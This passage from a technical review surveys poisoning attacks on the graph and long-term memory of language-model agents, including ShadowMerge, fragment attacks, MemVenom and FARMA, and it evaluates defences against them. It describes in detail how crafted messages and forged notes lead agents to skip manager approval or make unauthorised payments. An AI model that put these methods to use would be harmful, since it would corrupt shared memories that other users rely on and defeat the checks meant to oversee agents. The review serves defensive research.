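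A related attack changes existing documents instead of adding new ones. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that altering less than 0.05% of a collection's text cut accuracy from 95% to 50%. Chen and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison because it requires full access to the database.

### A test on building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports an independent test in which the graph was harder to attack than the text. The test used LightRAG with UK building rules, with up to five planted passages for each of 150 questions. The graph attack, modelled on GragPoison, succeeded on 22 questions, and the text attack, modelled on PoisonedRAG, succeeded on 33. This result does not directly contradict Liang and colleagues, because the test left out the claim that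 the false relation was more recent, which had been the most effective part of GragPoison's wording.

He also used a stricter measure, which counted an attack as successful only if the answer omitted the correct value and included the attacker's. Under the looser measure, which counted every answer that omitted the correct value, the text attack succeeded about 61% of the time, close to PoisonedRAG's results on LightRAG in the earlier study. The graph attack succeeded only about 51% of the time, far below GragPoison's 77–95%, so the scoring does not explain the whole difference.

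False updates were much more effective. When invented amendment notices were planted for three rules, all 18 answers repeated the new value and said that it had replaced the old one. The scoring marked many of these answers correct because they still mentioned the true value, even though someone following them would use the false one.

LightRAG's prompt contains both source passages and descriptions from the graph. The most useful defence was a filter that removed any passage whose source document was not on an approved list. It cut the graph attack's success rate from 15.7% to 2.3% without causing the system to refuse questions.

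None of the remaining successes cited a planted passage. He examined the full prompt for two of them and found the false claim in the descriptions of entities and relations. LightRAG had merged these from several documents without recording which document each part came from, so the filter could not remove them.

A genuine amendment that was not on the list got through in the same way. With the amendment in the collection, the system answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 3 without it. The paper concludes that the system must check documents before indexing them, because filtering out passages later leaves their content in the graph.

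## Conflicting relations in shared graph memory

To use GragPoison or KEPo, an attacker must be able to add documents to a collection. ShadowMerge, an attack that Luo and colleagues published in May 2026, requires only an ordinary account on an agent whose graph memory serves several users. The attacker sends the agent one message, and the memory extracts a false relation from it and attaches that relation to an entity that other users ask about. Another user's agent later retrieves the relation as evidence.

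The attacker cannot inspect or edit the graph or control the other user's session. The attacker must choose a target question in advance and guess which entity the memory will search around when someone asks it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not cover settings where an outsider has no basis for such a guess.

### Anchor, channel and conflict

Luo and colleagues write a relation as $(a, r, v)$, where $a is an entity, $r$ the name of the relation and $v$ its value. The anchor $a_t$ is the entity in the target question through which the attack works. The relation channel $C_a(r)$ is the set of relation names around an anchor that the memory treats as equivalent to $r$ and retrieves together. For example, "lives in" and "resides in" would normally share a channel.

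In a channel-aligned conflict, a genuine relation $\pi^+$ and a poisoned relation $\pi^-$ have the same anchor and the same channel but different values:

$$\pi^+ = (a_t, r^+, v^+), \quad \pi^- = (a_t, r^-, v^-), \quad r^- \in C_{a_t}(r^+), \quad v^- \neq v^+$$

Nitric oxide, a gas that widens blood vessels, makes a simple illustration. Suppose that a clinical assistant's shared memory holds the relation (nitric oxide, effect on blood vessels, widening), which came from an honest user. An attacker sends a message that gives the effect as narrowing. Four things then have to happen:

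1. Extraction. A model reads the message and produces a triplet such as (nitric oxide, acts on vessels by, narrowing). If it extracts nothing, or makes some other entity the subject, the attack fails here.
2. Merging. The memory compares "nitric oxide" with its existing nodes, finds a match and attaches the new relation to the same node as the genuine one. If the message had used an unusual abbreviation, the memory might have created a separate node instead.
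3. Retrieval. Another user asks how nitric oxide affects blood vessels. The memory finds the node and returns the relations around it, including the false one.
4. Answer. The model sees "narrowing" in its evidence, probably next to "widening", and has to decide which to believe.

A current model would probably answer this question correctly from its own knowledge. The attack is more dangerous when the memory is the only source of the answer, for example when the agent needs to know which account a supplier uses or whether a manager has approved a type of payment.

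The two relations' names don't have to match exactly, but they must fall in the same channel. If the extraction model had stored the false claim under "studied in connection with", the claim might still be attached to nitric oxide but would not compete directly with the genuine answer.

### The probability that the attack maximises

Luo and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a product of two probabilities. Let $M$ be the event that the memory extracts the poisoned relation from the attacker's message and merges it onto the anchor, and $R$ the event that the memory returns this relation for the target question. The attacker chooses the message to maximise

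$$\Pr(M)\cdot \Pr(R \mid M)$$

The two probabilities multiply, so a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. A message that closely resembles the question is useless if the memory extracts the wrong relation from it. If the memory stores the relation correctly in 90% of cases but returns it for only half of the questions, the product is 45%.

The formula leaves out the last step, in which the model either accepts the relation as true or rejects it. Luo and colleagues focus on the earlier steps because the attacker has more control over them.

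The attack prepares its message in three stages:

- Anchor selects the entity. A good choice is one that future questions are likely to involve, that an extraction model recognises reliably, and whose names don't also refer to something else. The attacker estimates all this from public questions and public models.
- Inscribe selects the relation and the value. The relation should fall in the same channel as the genuine one, and the value should support the wrong answer in a suitable format, such as a product number for a shopping assistant.
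- Render turns the relation into an ordinary-looking message from which the memory will extract that relation again. It favours wording that matches the target question but not unrelated ones, so the result is the opposite of a hub.

Luo and colleagues put the cost of preparing one message with GPT-4o at about half a US cent.

### Results on three assistants

Luo and colleagues built three assistants with LightAgent, an open-source agent framework, and connected them to Mem0's graph memory. The first answered clinical questions from PubMedQA, and the second recommended products from WebShop. The third carried out only risky simulated tasks from ToolEmu, such as payments, file sharing and access to health records. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, which also extracted the relations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results.

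Each of the 113 anchors had a separate experiment, and memories did not carry over between them. The memory first took in 20 background interactions about other subjects, then one genuine interaction about the anchor, and then the attacker's message. Five target queries related to the anchor and ten unrelated, benign queries followed, for a total of 565 target queries and 1,130 benign ones. The memory returned up to ten results per query. An attack succeeded if the final answer matched the attacker's target, and in ToolEmu the agent also had to call a tool with the matching details.

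| Attack | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average success | Unrelated tasks still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% | 97.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% | 97.6% |
| GragPoison, adapted | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% | 98.3% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

Without an attack, the agents got 98.4% of the tasks unrelated to the anchor right, so someone who checked general performance would hardly notice ShadowMerge. But these tasks don't show whether the false relation also corrupted answers to other kinds of questions about the same entity.

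Luo and colleagues also found that, with ShadowMerge, the memory extracted and merged the poisoned relation in 95.8% of cases and returned it in 94.8%. With adapted GragPoison, the memory returned the poisoned relation in only 57.9%. This gap in retrieval accounts for most, but not all, of the difference in success. If every success required retrieval, agents that retrieved the false relation gave the attacker's answer about 99% of the time with ShadowMerge and about 75% of the time with GragPoison.

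Ranking may explain that second difference. In ShadowMerge's 534 retrievals with a recorded rank, a poisoned relation came first in 91.6% and in the top three in 98.1%. For GragPoison, 26.2% came first. A model may give more weight to the first result. But ShadowMerge's relation also states the wrong answer more directly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks. The original MINJA shortens its hint over many queries, but the adapted version had only one message. The adapted GragPoison had one message for the false relation and up to three in support, but its description doesn't mention the false dates that were the most effective part of the original's wording. Neither attack was designed to survive extraction from a chat message. The results are good evidence that older attacks transfer badly to graph memory, but weaker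 evidence about how well a determined attacker could adapt them.

The results also lack an attack success rate for the clean memory. An agent may sometimes pick the attacker's answer by chance, especially in WebShop, where it chooses from a list of products. Chance probably contributed little on PubMedQA and ToolEmu, where some of the older attacks scored between 0% and 15%. On WebShop, even a plain false statement reached 44.1%, and it is hard to tell how much of that was due to the attack.

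### Weakening one stage at a time

To find out what each stage contributes, Luo and colleagues replaced one stage at a time with a simpler version and kept the other two. They used ten anchors from each dataset. In a separate test on the same anchors, they ran the full attack but had a model reword the attacker's message before the memory processed it.

| Version | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average success |
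|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 92% | 90% | 92% | 91.3% |
| Simpler choice of anchor | 80% | 60% | 30% | 56.7% |
| Template in place of the chosen relation and value | 62% | 72% | 28% | 54.0% |
| Simple paraphrase in place of Render | 72% | 82% | 12% | 55.3% |
| Full attack, message reworded before storage | 94% | 80% | 100% | 91.3% |

Each replacement lowered the score by about 35 points on average, with the largest drops on ToolEmu. Luo and colleagues suggest that a paper or a product usually has an identifier that a message will almost always include, while a workflow has fewer such identifiers, so a poor choice of anchor causes a larger drop.

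These figures are rough because each dataset has only ten anchors. Each dataset has 50 target queries, but the five queries for each anchor depend on the same stored relation, so if the memory fails to merge that relation, all five usually fail. A difference of ten points could therefore come from one anchor, but the drops on ToolEmu are large enough to be convincing anyway.

### Why rewording the message did not help

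Write-time rephrasing uses a model to reword each message before storing it in memory. It can work against attacks that depend on an exact string, such as AgentPoison's trigger. ShadowMerge's average attack success rate was 91.3% both with and without rephrasing.

Rewording does little against the attack because the memory stores an anchor, a relation and a value, all of which survive a faithful paraphrase. "Nitric oxide narrows blood vessels" and "blood vessels become narrower in response to nitric oxide" produce nearly the same triplet. The rewording model also had instructions to preserve the meaning and all important details, so it was unlikely to remove the false claim. Rewording that dropped details might work better against the attack, but it would also remove the names and values that make a graph memory useful.

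This result seems to conflict with the ablation in which a simple paraphrase replaced Render. That replacement lowered success on ToolEmu to 12%, while rewording Render's finished message raised it to 100%. Besides changing the style, Render probably makes the message name the entity and the value clearly enough for the extraction model to pick them up, and a careful paraphrase of that message would keep both.

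Rewording is only one possible check on incoming text, and the experiment applied it only to the attacker's message. But the same reasoning applies to any filter that judges how a message is written, because a false statement about a supplier's bank account has the same form as a true one.

### Other models and Graphiti

The attack's success didn't depend much on the model. When DeepSeek-V4 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions instead of GPT-5.5, the success rate rose to 96.7% and 95.3%, respectively. When they extracted the relations, it was 86.0% and 96.0%.

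Luo and colleagues also ran the ten ToolEmu anchors on Graphiti. It extracted the poisoned relation every time, but merged it onto the right entity and returned it in only 80% of cases. The attack succeeded in 80% of cases, compared with 92% on Mem0. Graphiti's stricter handling of duplicates may have kept some false relations from being attached to the anchor.

Ten anchors are too few to establish how exposed Graphiti is. If the result means that the attack worked for eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 44% to 97%. In a different test, of five memory systems under the same attack, Graphiti's exposure was low. The ToolEmu result shows that ShadowMerge can work outside Mem0, but not how often.

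### Conditions that favour the attack

All users in the experiment wrote to and read from one shared memory. Without sharing, the attacker's message would reach only the attacker's own agent. Mem0's advice to restrict searches by user would therefore stop the attack as tested, unless the attacker gained access to the victim's account. The results still apply to applications that need a shared memory, such as an assistant that collects what a hospital department or a sales team has learned.

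Luo and colleagues also limited retrieval to the graph, switching off the flat text memories that the normal graph mode of 2025 returned as well. Text memories would have shown the model the honest user's statement a second time, but they might also have repeated the attacker's, so it isn't clear whether they would have helped the user or the attacker.

The small number of genuine memories is a more serious concern. When the queries began, the memory had processed 22 interactions, and only one of them was a genuine statement about the anchor. The model had to choose between one true claim and one false one, with no other evidence for either. Luo and colleagues raised the number of background interactions to 30 and then 40, and attack success was 97.3% and 90.0%, respectively. But they sampled the background from interactions that did not concern the anchor, so most of it couldn't support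 the true claim. WebShop became somewhat harder to attack with 40 background interactions, which they attribute to more competition around the products.

A better test would increase the number of genuine statements about the anchor itself. An entity that a team discusses every day might have ten relations in the same channel, all from different people and in agreement. A single contradiction could then drop out of the search results or look like a mistake. MINJA's success on hospital data fell by more than half when the store held more genuine records, which is some reason to expect an effect here. But many useful facts in a real memory come up only once, and for those the one-against-one test is realistic.

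The order of the messages also helped the attacker, because the false statement always came second. Chhikara and colleagues describe Mem0 as marking older relations invalid when newer ones conflict with them. If the tested version did this, it may sometimes have invalidated the genuine relation and left the agent with only the false one. Luo and colleagues describe the failure as an unresolved conflict that persists until retrieval, but they tracked only the poisoned relation through the memory, so their measurements can't show how often the model saw both relations.

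The agents were instructed to use evidence from the shared memory when it was relevant, which is reasonable for an assistant with a memory but makes them more likely to trust a stored claim. The ToolEmu agent was also instructed to verify key details, such as the recipient and the amount, before any high-risk action, but ShadowMerge still succeeded on 97% of that agent's queries. If an agent checks a false recipient against the poisoned memory, the recipient will appear correct.

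Mem0 has since replaced the graph mode used in this test with one that has no typed relations, so an attacker has no relations to match. Two text memories about the same entity could still conflict. The open-source version of Mem0 now keeps both, so the attacker's memory would have to outrank the genuine one.

### Controls that Luo and colleagues propose

Luo and colleagues argue that a defence has to examine relations as well as text. They suggest that a memory system should check whether a new value conflicts with existing values on the same anchor and channel, whether the writer has the authority to change that channel, and whether other users should see an unresolved conflict. They say a defence could record the origin of each edge, check the writer's authority, resolve conflicts at the level of relations, limit visibility between users, and check consistency at retrieval.

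They tested none of these and note that the delays, false alarms and loss of useful sharing would need separate study. Other 2026 work gives some idea of how each might perform.

#### Origin and authority

Systems commonly record who wrote an edge by adding a cryptographic signature to each record. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves that an authorised component wrote the record, but not that the content is true. In ShadowMerge, the attacker has a legitimate account and writes through the normal interface, so the signature on the false relation would be valid.

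A record's origin is more useful when it determines what the record may do. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) assigns authority when a record enters the memory, and later summaries or rewrites cannot raise it. Records from untrusted sources can't authorise anything, an agent's own records can inform an answer, and records from trusted tools or the user can support an action. This would help against a hostile web page. In a shared memory, though, ShadowMerge's attacker is also a user, so the system would need to distinguish the user who is asking from other users, and perhaps decide which users have authority on a given subject. For example, it might give a finance manager authority over a supplier's bank details but not a colleague in another department.

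*When Old Facts Return* (2026) argues that a memory should treat a statement as an authoritative change only if the system that supplied it can establish the statement's origin and scope. Otherwise, any text could gain that authority by claiming to be a correction. Statements without it can stay in the memory as possible evidence or leave the matter unresolved.

#### Finding and resolving conflicts

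A system has to compare relations by anchor and channel to find the conflict that ShadowMerge creates. Graphiti checks whether a new relation contradicts existing ones that are related in meaning, so it could detect two relations that connect one supplier to two different bank accounts. *CALM* (2026) makes the comparison more explicit by looking for conflicts between memories that fill compatible "slots", meaning the same attribute of the same entity. It keeps conflicting statements as separate records.

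Once a system finds a conflict, it must decide which claim to believe. The system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) has a model compare each new entity with its nearest neighbours in the graph before saving it. If they conflict, the system updates the old entry when the new evidence is more authoritative, rejects the new one when the old evidence is stronger, or refers both to a person. The first two options require some measure of authority, so they depend on the origin of each claim. The third is safe but would become tiring in a busy shared memory, because people change jobs, addresses and plans all the time.

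Existing systems often fail to recognise even genuine changes to facts. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites scores of 18.0 for Mem0 and 7.0 for Graphiti on single-step questions in a benchmark of changed facts. Such systems are unlikely to be good at rejecting false changes.

Attackers can also exploit automatic conflict resolution. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, studied Graphiti memories built from conversations between two people. They treated one speaker as the attacker and the other as the victim, and let the attacker add one message that contradicted a fact the victim had stated. Graphiti marked 158 of the 187 targeted facts as expired, but none when the added message was unrelated.

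An application that searched only valid facts then got 64% of its previously correct answers wrong, compared with 5% after an unrelated message. This happened even when a check removed every fact the attacker had contributed. The false statement never reached the prompt, but it had already caused the true one to expire. ShadowMerge works only if its relation appears in the evidence, so checking who wrote the relation could in principle catch it, but such a check comes too late to prevent a true fact from expiring.

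#### Limits on visibility

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, tested a memory that several cooperating agents share. It traces each record back through the records and sources from which it came, and first excludes everything that the requesting agent may not read. It then ranks the remaining records by

$$\text{Score}(m, q, a) = s(m, q)\,\rho(m, a)$$

where $s$ is the similarity between record $m$ and query $q$, and $\rho$ is a trust value between 0 and 1 for record $m$ and agent $a$. The trust value falls if any ancestor of the record is untrusted, private or revoked. Before a risky action, a further rule blocks the action if any of its supporting memories has such an ancestor.

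The system succeeded on 95% of 2,700 synthetic tasks but chose exactly the right response on only 73%, because a cautious refusal often counted as a success. The benchmark supplied the trust labels, as in the test of source labels against GragPoison. The system also does not look for contradictions, so if two users with the same permissions and trust level disagreed about a bank account, both claims would pass.

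Hiding users' contributions from each other entirely would stop ShadowMerge, but it would remove much of the benefit of sharing. Fei and colleagues measured the loss on HippoRAG 2, using two-person conversations in which more than half of the victim's questions depended on something the other speaker had said. With no attack present, blocking the other speaker's contributions cut the share of relevant records in the top five results from 39.5% to 21.5%.

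#### Where to apply the check

When a record's origin is checked also matters. Fei and colleagues describe an attack that adds only edges, which change the ranking so that the agent reads the wrong genuine records. Checking who wrote each record doesn't reveal the attack. They extended the check to drop any selected record within two steps of an edge from the attacker, but this kept the correct record in the top five for only 17% of attacked queries, compared with 50% with no defence. The attacker's edges ended next to the victim's own records, so the check discarded those too.

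The rule that worked applies before ranking. When the memory selects records for one user, it counts another writer's edge only if the edge connects to one of that writer's own records. With this rule, the correct record stayed in the top five for 59% of attacked queries, almost exactly as often as when Fei and colleagues deleted the attacker's edges by hand. Ordinary retrieval did not get worse. The same principle applies to expired facts. When one speaker contradicts another's fact, the fact no longer expires for the speaker it belongs to.

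This rule alone would not stop ShadowMerge, because the false relation is the attacker's own record and can still be selected for the prompt. In the test with contradicting messages, Fei and colleagues combined the rule with the check that removed every fact from the other speaker, and lost only one previously correct answer. That check would seldom be practical in a real shared memory, since it also removes everything true that the other speaker contributed.

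## Records that do harm only when retrieved together

In ShadowMerge, one record contains the whole false claim, so someone who knew the facts could spot it by reading that record. An attacker can also spread the support for a misleading conclusion across several records, none of which contains the conclusion. The agent draws it when one query returns all of the records.

### An example with two fragments

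In the Northgate example, record B says that payments to Northgate above 5,000 need a manager's approval. Suppose an attacker adds two records:

- P: Northgate bills its spring order in three instalments.
- Q: The firm books each instalment as a separate payment.

The user asks the agent to pay 12,000 for the spring order. The agent's action will probably depend on which records reach the prompt.

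| Records in the prompt | Likely result |
|---|---|
| B | The agent asks the manager |
| B and P | It asks, because the order still comes to 12,000 |
| B and Q | It asks, because nothing mentions instalments |
| B, P and Q | It makes three payments of 4,000 without asking |

Neither planted record mentions approval, gives an instruction or contradicts anything in the store, so checking P and Q separately reveals no problem. Record B is intact, and the agent follows it exactly. If Q describes the firm's real practice, the attacker only needs to plant P.

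When Q arrives, a stricter check could compare it with the records already in the store. But the check would have to work out which of those records matter for a question nobody has asked yet. A new record added to a store of 1,000 forms 1,000 pairs and about 500,000 groups of three with the existing records.

### Fragments in the MemPoison benchmark

*MemPoison*, a benchmark by Gao, Xia and colleagues, measures how well such attacks work. (*Hijacking Agent Memory* (2026) describes an unrelated attack with the same name.) Its 1,227 cases have three levels:

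- L1, with 353 cases, plants one openly harmful record.
- L2, with 253 cases, divides the harmful content between several plausible records.
- L3, with 621 cases, plants one record that stays dormant until a certain situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report.

The attacker can write only through normal channels, meaning user messages, tool outputs and messages from other agents. The benchmark ran each case on ten models and three kinds of memory, which stored whole chunks of text, separate facts, or notes with summaries. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 45.4% for L1, 51.7% for L2 and 76.7% for L3.

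The L2 figure doesn't show how often an attacker's first attempt would work. The project started with 4,270 candidate L2 cases. Many dropped out as duplicates or for other technical reasons, but reviewers also removed or repaired cases whose fragments didn't mislead the agent when combined. It seems difficult to write fragments that look natural separately and still work together.

In the benchmark's tests, L2 success was low at small values of k and rose steeply from about k=2. Accuracy on clean tasks stayed roughly level from k=1 upwards, so the longer prompts weren't simply confusing the models. The main experiments used k=3, so an attack with three fragments had to fill all three places for retrieved records in the prompt.

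The rise is so steep because the attack needs both records. Suppose that P and Q each reach the prompt 40% of the time at a small k and 80% at a larger one, independently of each other. The larger k doubles the chance of retrieving the record that a one-record attack needs, but it quadruples the chance of retrieving both P and Q, from 16% to 64%.

The benchmark ranked records by the words they shared with the query, not by embeddings, so the exact shape of the curve may differ in other systems.

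### How much the fragments depend on each other

To find out whether the fragments really work together, *MemPoison* removed them from the prompt and ran the query again. Let $\Delta_P$ be the drop in the answer's match with the attacker's target when P is removed, and define $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_{PQ}$ in the same way for Q and for both. The interaction between them is

$$\Omega = \Delta_P + \Delta_Q - \Delta_{PQ}$$

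In the Northgate example, the answer scores 1 if the agent skips approval and 0 if it asks. Removing P, Q or both lowers the score by 1, so $\Omega = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If the effects of the two records added up, $\Omega$ would be 0. If either record could mislead the agent without the other, removing just one would change nothing, and $\Omega$ would be −1.

In L2 cases where all the fragments reached the prompt, removing fragments jointly lowered the score by 0.478 on average, and the average $\Omega$ was 0.176. If both averages cover the same pairs, removing a single fragment lowered the score by about 0.33, or two thirds of the joint effect. The fragments therefore depended on each other, but less completely than P and Q do. Some probably caused part of the harm alone. In the benchmark's illustration of L2, one of the three fragments contains the attacker's web address.

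### What write-time filters caught

Most of the defences the benchmark tested examine a record before it enters the store. They have access to earlier records but not to later ones or the eventual question. The table gives attack success rates for some of the defences tested.

| Defence | L1, one harmful record | L2, fragments | L3, dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
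| Consistency check against trusted records | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Filter for unusual content | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| All three combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |

*MemPoison* concludes that write-time defences handle direct attacks (L1) much better than fragments (L2). The consistency check fits this conclusion, cutting L1 success by 89% and L2 success by only 56%. But the filter for unusual content cut L1 success by only 9% and L2 success by 61%. Lowering the rank of less trusted sources at retrieval also worked far better on L2 than on L1.

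This is probably because an attack split across several records can fail if any one of them is stopped. If a filter has an independent 30% chance of stopping each record, it stops a single-record attack 30% of the time but stops at least one record in a set of three 66% of the time. Splitting the content makes each record harder to recognise but gives the defence more chances to stop the attack.

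An audit of the write-time defences found the same weakness at retrieval. In 38.6% of L2 runs, all the fragments entered the store but not all of them reached the prompt. When all of them reached the prompt, they affected the answer 83.6% of the time, although the audit counted any drop in the score after their removal as an effect.

None of the defences in the table lowered accuracy on clean tasks by more than a point. For the consistency check and the filter for unusual content, this is little evidence about false alarms, because the clean runs contained only background records, which both admit without examining them. A separate test with legitimate updates included a control that rejected every new record. With that control, attack success fell to 3.7%, but the agent answered only 2.2% of questions about the updates correctly.

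### Getting the pieces into one prompt

An attacker who uses fragments therefore has to make sure that the agent retrieves them together. *MemIncept*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an attack that sends the agent a set of harmless-looking queries, which the agent saves as records. An automated search refines the queries so that they jointly lead towards the attacker's outcome and stay close in meaning to the questions that victims are likely to ask. One such question should then retrieve several of the records.

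According to *MemIncept*, these sets worked much better than single-record attacks and about as well as openly malicious records, and were hard for both automated filters and people to flag. The ten coordinated records that passed Pathak and Sharma's gate also looked harmless individually, but that gate measured only how many queries each record would reach, not its content.

Links between records can also cause them to be retrieved together. *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attacks web agents that work from screenshots and keep a graph memory of text and images. The attacker plants a small group of linked records with different functions. One has an image that resembles any web page carrying a particular visual mark, so the agent retrieves it whenever it sees such a page. Its links lead to a record containing the attacker's task and to another whose image pushes the model to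 put recalled memories ahead of the user's request. Only the first record has to match what the agent sees.

Zhang and colleagues tested three web-agent frameworks and four models with malicious tasks such as visiting a phishing page, leaking private data or making an unauthorised payment. The attack's highest success rate was 99.15%, on agents using GPT-5-family models, and ordinary tasks were largely unaffected. The attacker can also change the malicious task by replacing only one record.

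MemVenom's records are less harmless than P and Q, because one of MemVenom's contains the attacker's task. A check that read every record, including any text inside images, could in principle find it. The attacker also has to add the records before the system indexes its memory and get the mark onto a page that the agent visits.

Zhang and colleagues say the attacker has no access to the retriever, but their method for designing the mark uses the retriever's image encoder and the embeddings of existing records. A real attacker would probably need a close substitute for both.

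### A vote among memories

Checking records against each other might seem a natural answer to such attacks. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, propose a defence that does this each time the agent retrieves memories:

1. The system retrieves several records, four in the main tests.
2. For each record separately, a model explains how it would respond to the query using that record. The system reduces the explanation to a short chain of entities and relations.
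3. A model summarises the most common line of reasoning, then judges whether each chain is consistent with it.
4. The system drops the records behind inconsistent chains and saves those chains as "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with the saved lessons and revises it if they are similar.

The method assumes that most records are genuine, so a poisoned one should stand out. Against AgentPoison on a medical-records agent, A-MemGuard cut the attack's retrieval success rate from 100% to about 2% or less, and its end-to-end success rate from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retriever. The benefit was smaller on a general question-answering task, where attack success in one configuration fell only from 48% to 43%. None of the end-to-end results in the main tests reached the reduction of over 95% claimed in the abstract. Against MINJA, attack success fell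 from about 67% to 26% with one model and from 66% to 23% with another.

Retrieving more records made the vote more reliable. In one test on the medical agent, attack success fell from 42% with two retrieved records to 4% with eight, presumably because the vote included more genuine records. But retrieving more records also helps fragment attacks, so a setting that strengthens the vote may expose the agent to them. A vote needs more than one record, so *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that adapted A-MemGuard, had to skip the check when there was only one.

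A-MemGuard would probably not stop P and Q either. Although it examines the whole retrieved set, it builds each chain from one record, so P and Q never appear in the same chain. The chains would be about instalments and bookkeeping, and none would end with the agent skipping approval. The model reaches that conclusion only after the vote, when it reads the remaining records together. Wei and colleagues tested attacks in which each record can mislead the agent by itself, but not attacks split across several records.

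### Records that vouch for one another

An attacker can defeat the vote more directly by repeating the planted note. Suppose the memory holds three genuine notes that the agent asked the manager before paying Northgate, and one planted note that approval is already in place. With k=4, the search returns all four, and A-MemGuard drops the planted note because it disagrees with the rest. If the attacker adds two more notes that agree with the planted one, and the search returns three planted notes and one genuine one, A-MemGuard would drop the genuine note instead. It could even save that note's reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

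*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) describes FARMA, an attack that exploits this weakness by targeting the notes in which an agent records its past decisions. The attacker plants three notes that record a required safety step, such as validating patient data, as already done. The attacker then adds ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent, each with a larger number of past runs. Together, the notes take up more of the k places, agree with each other, and suggest a long track record, although none contains an instruction to skip anything.

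FARMA requires more access than ShadowMerge, because the attacker writes directly to the memory and labels the notes as the agent's own verified work. The table shows attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini. SENTINEL is the defence that Karamchandani and colleagues propose.

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard, rule-based version | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
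| Shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

For patient records, the results were the same with two larger models, and a version of A-MemGuard that used a language model as judge also stopped none of the attacks. The attack worked only about half the time on the other two agents, probably because they could see search results or product listings when they decided.

The experiment is a weak test of whether repetition can outvote genuine memories, because the prompt in the patient-records task contained no evidence against the forged notes. Karamchandani and colleagues also report no figures for the first three notes without the ten that cite them. They describe A-MemGuard as comparing new records with clusters of old ones, which differs from the procedure that Wei and colleagues published. The argument is still sound, because a majority vote cannot protect an agent if the attacker supplies most of the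 records.

Removing either of the fragments P and Q makes the other harmless, so a defence has to find only one of them. But if several forged notes all say that the manager has approved a payment, removing one changes little, and the defence has to find nearly all of them.

### What SENTINEL examines

SENTINEL passes records through several simple filters for keywords, sources and suspicious patterns, and then through a component called the Reasoning Guard. The Guard looks for five signs of forgery:

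- an outside source writing in the style of the agent's decision log;
- a claim to more past runs than the store contains;
- many stock phrases about established practice;
- a claim of perfect results over a large number of runs;
- an opening phrase typical of forged notes.

Each sign scores between 0 and 1 and contributes a fifth of the total. The Guard rejects a record if the total exceeds 0.5, so at least three signs must be present. The check takes less than a millisecond per write and makes no model calls. Without the Guard, FARMA's success rate on patient records returned to 100%, while the Guard alone kept it at 0%. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 genuine notes.

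These results are less impressive than they look, because the list of stock phrases came from FARMA's own templates. Four of the signs depend mainly on wording or on a source label that the attacker can forge. The count of past runs is a better sign, since it compares a claim with something outside the text. But FARMA's notes cite the number of forged notes already in the store, so the count they cite could well be correct if the attacker filled the store before anyone installed SENTINEL.

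Karamchandani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the signs can paraphrase the notes and get past the Guard. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* measured this with its own reproduction of SENTINEL. Reworded notes succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-4o without a defence and 100% with SENTINEL. On the smaller Llama 3.1, the rate was 44% in both cases. A language model given the list of signs produced a successful note in its first batch of eight against every model tested.

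SENTINEL also blocked about a third of legitimate work in those tests. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* used three styles of genuine note, and SENTINEL rejected the one worded like an audit log, which probably explains the apparent conflict with the result on 326 genuine notes.

A detector trained only on the agent's genuine notes did little better. Reworded forgeries still succeeded 85% of the time on the two GPT models. A single forged note can look as ordinary as a real one, so repetition is not the only problem.

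*Proof-of-Execution Memory* proposes an alternative in which the trusted software that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate log, protected by a secret key. If the agent tries to skip a safety step, the software checks the log for a matching entry for the same case and carries out the step if it finds none. The wording and number of the notes don't affect this check. The method reduced attack success to 0% and blocked no legitimate work. With 1,000 log entries, a check took about 1.5 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time for one model call.

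The log protects only the decisions that a developer connects to it, and an old entry remains valid unless someone sets an expiry date. If approvals went through the same software, the log could show whether the manager had approved a payment to Northgate, but not whether Northgate bills in instalments, because that is not a step the agent took.

### Checking the whole retrieved set

To catch P and Q, a check would have to work out what the retrieved records imply together, and whether a risky decision depends on records from a doubtful source. One way would be to repeat the removal test from *MemPoison* while the agent is running. With ten retrieved records, removing each one in turn takes 10 extra runs, removing every pair takes another 45, and trying every combination takes 1,023 in total. The benchmark's removal analysis took about 11 days on four data-centre GPUs, even though the researchers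 already knew which records to remove. The full evaluation of all defences took three days.

A removal test also can't distinguish a hostile combination from a useful one. Many correct answers depend on several records, and systems such as A-MEM link notes for that purpose. Removing all the records from one writer at a time might be more practical. It would need only one extra run per writer and would remove both repeated notes and fragments together. This is untested, and an attacker with several accounts could spread the records between them.

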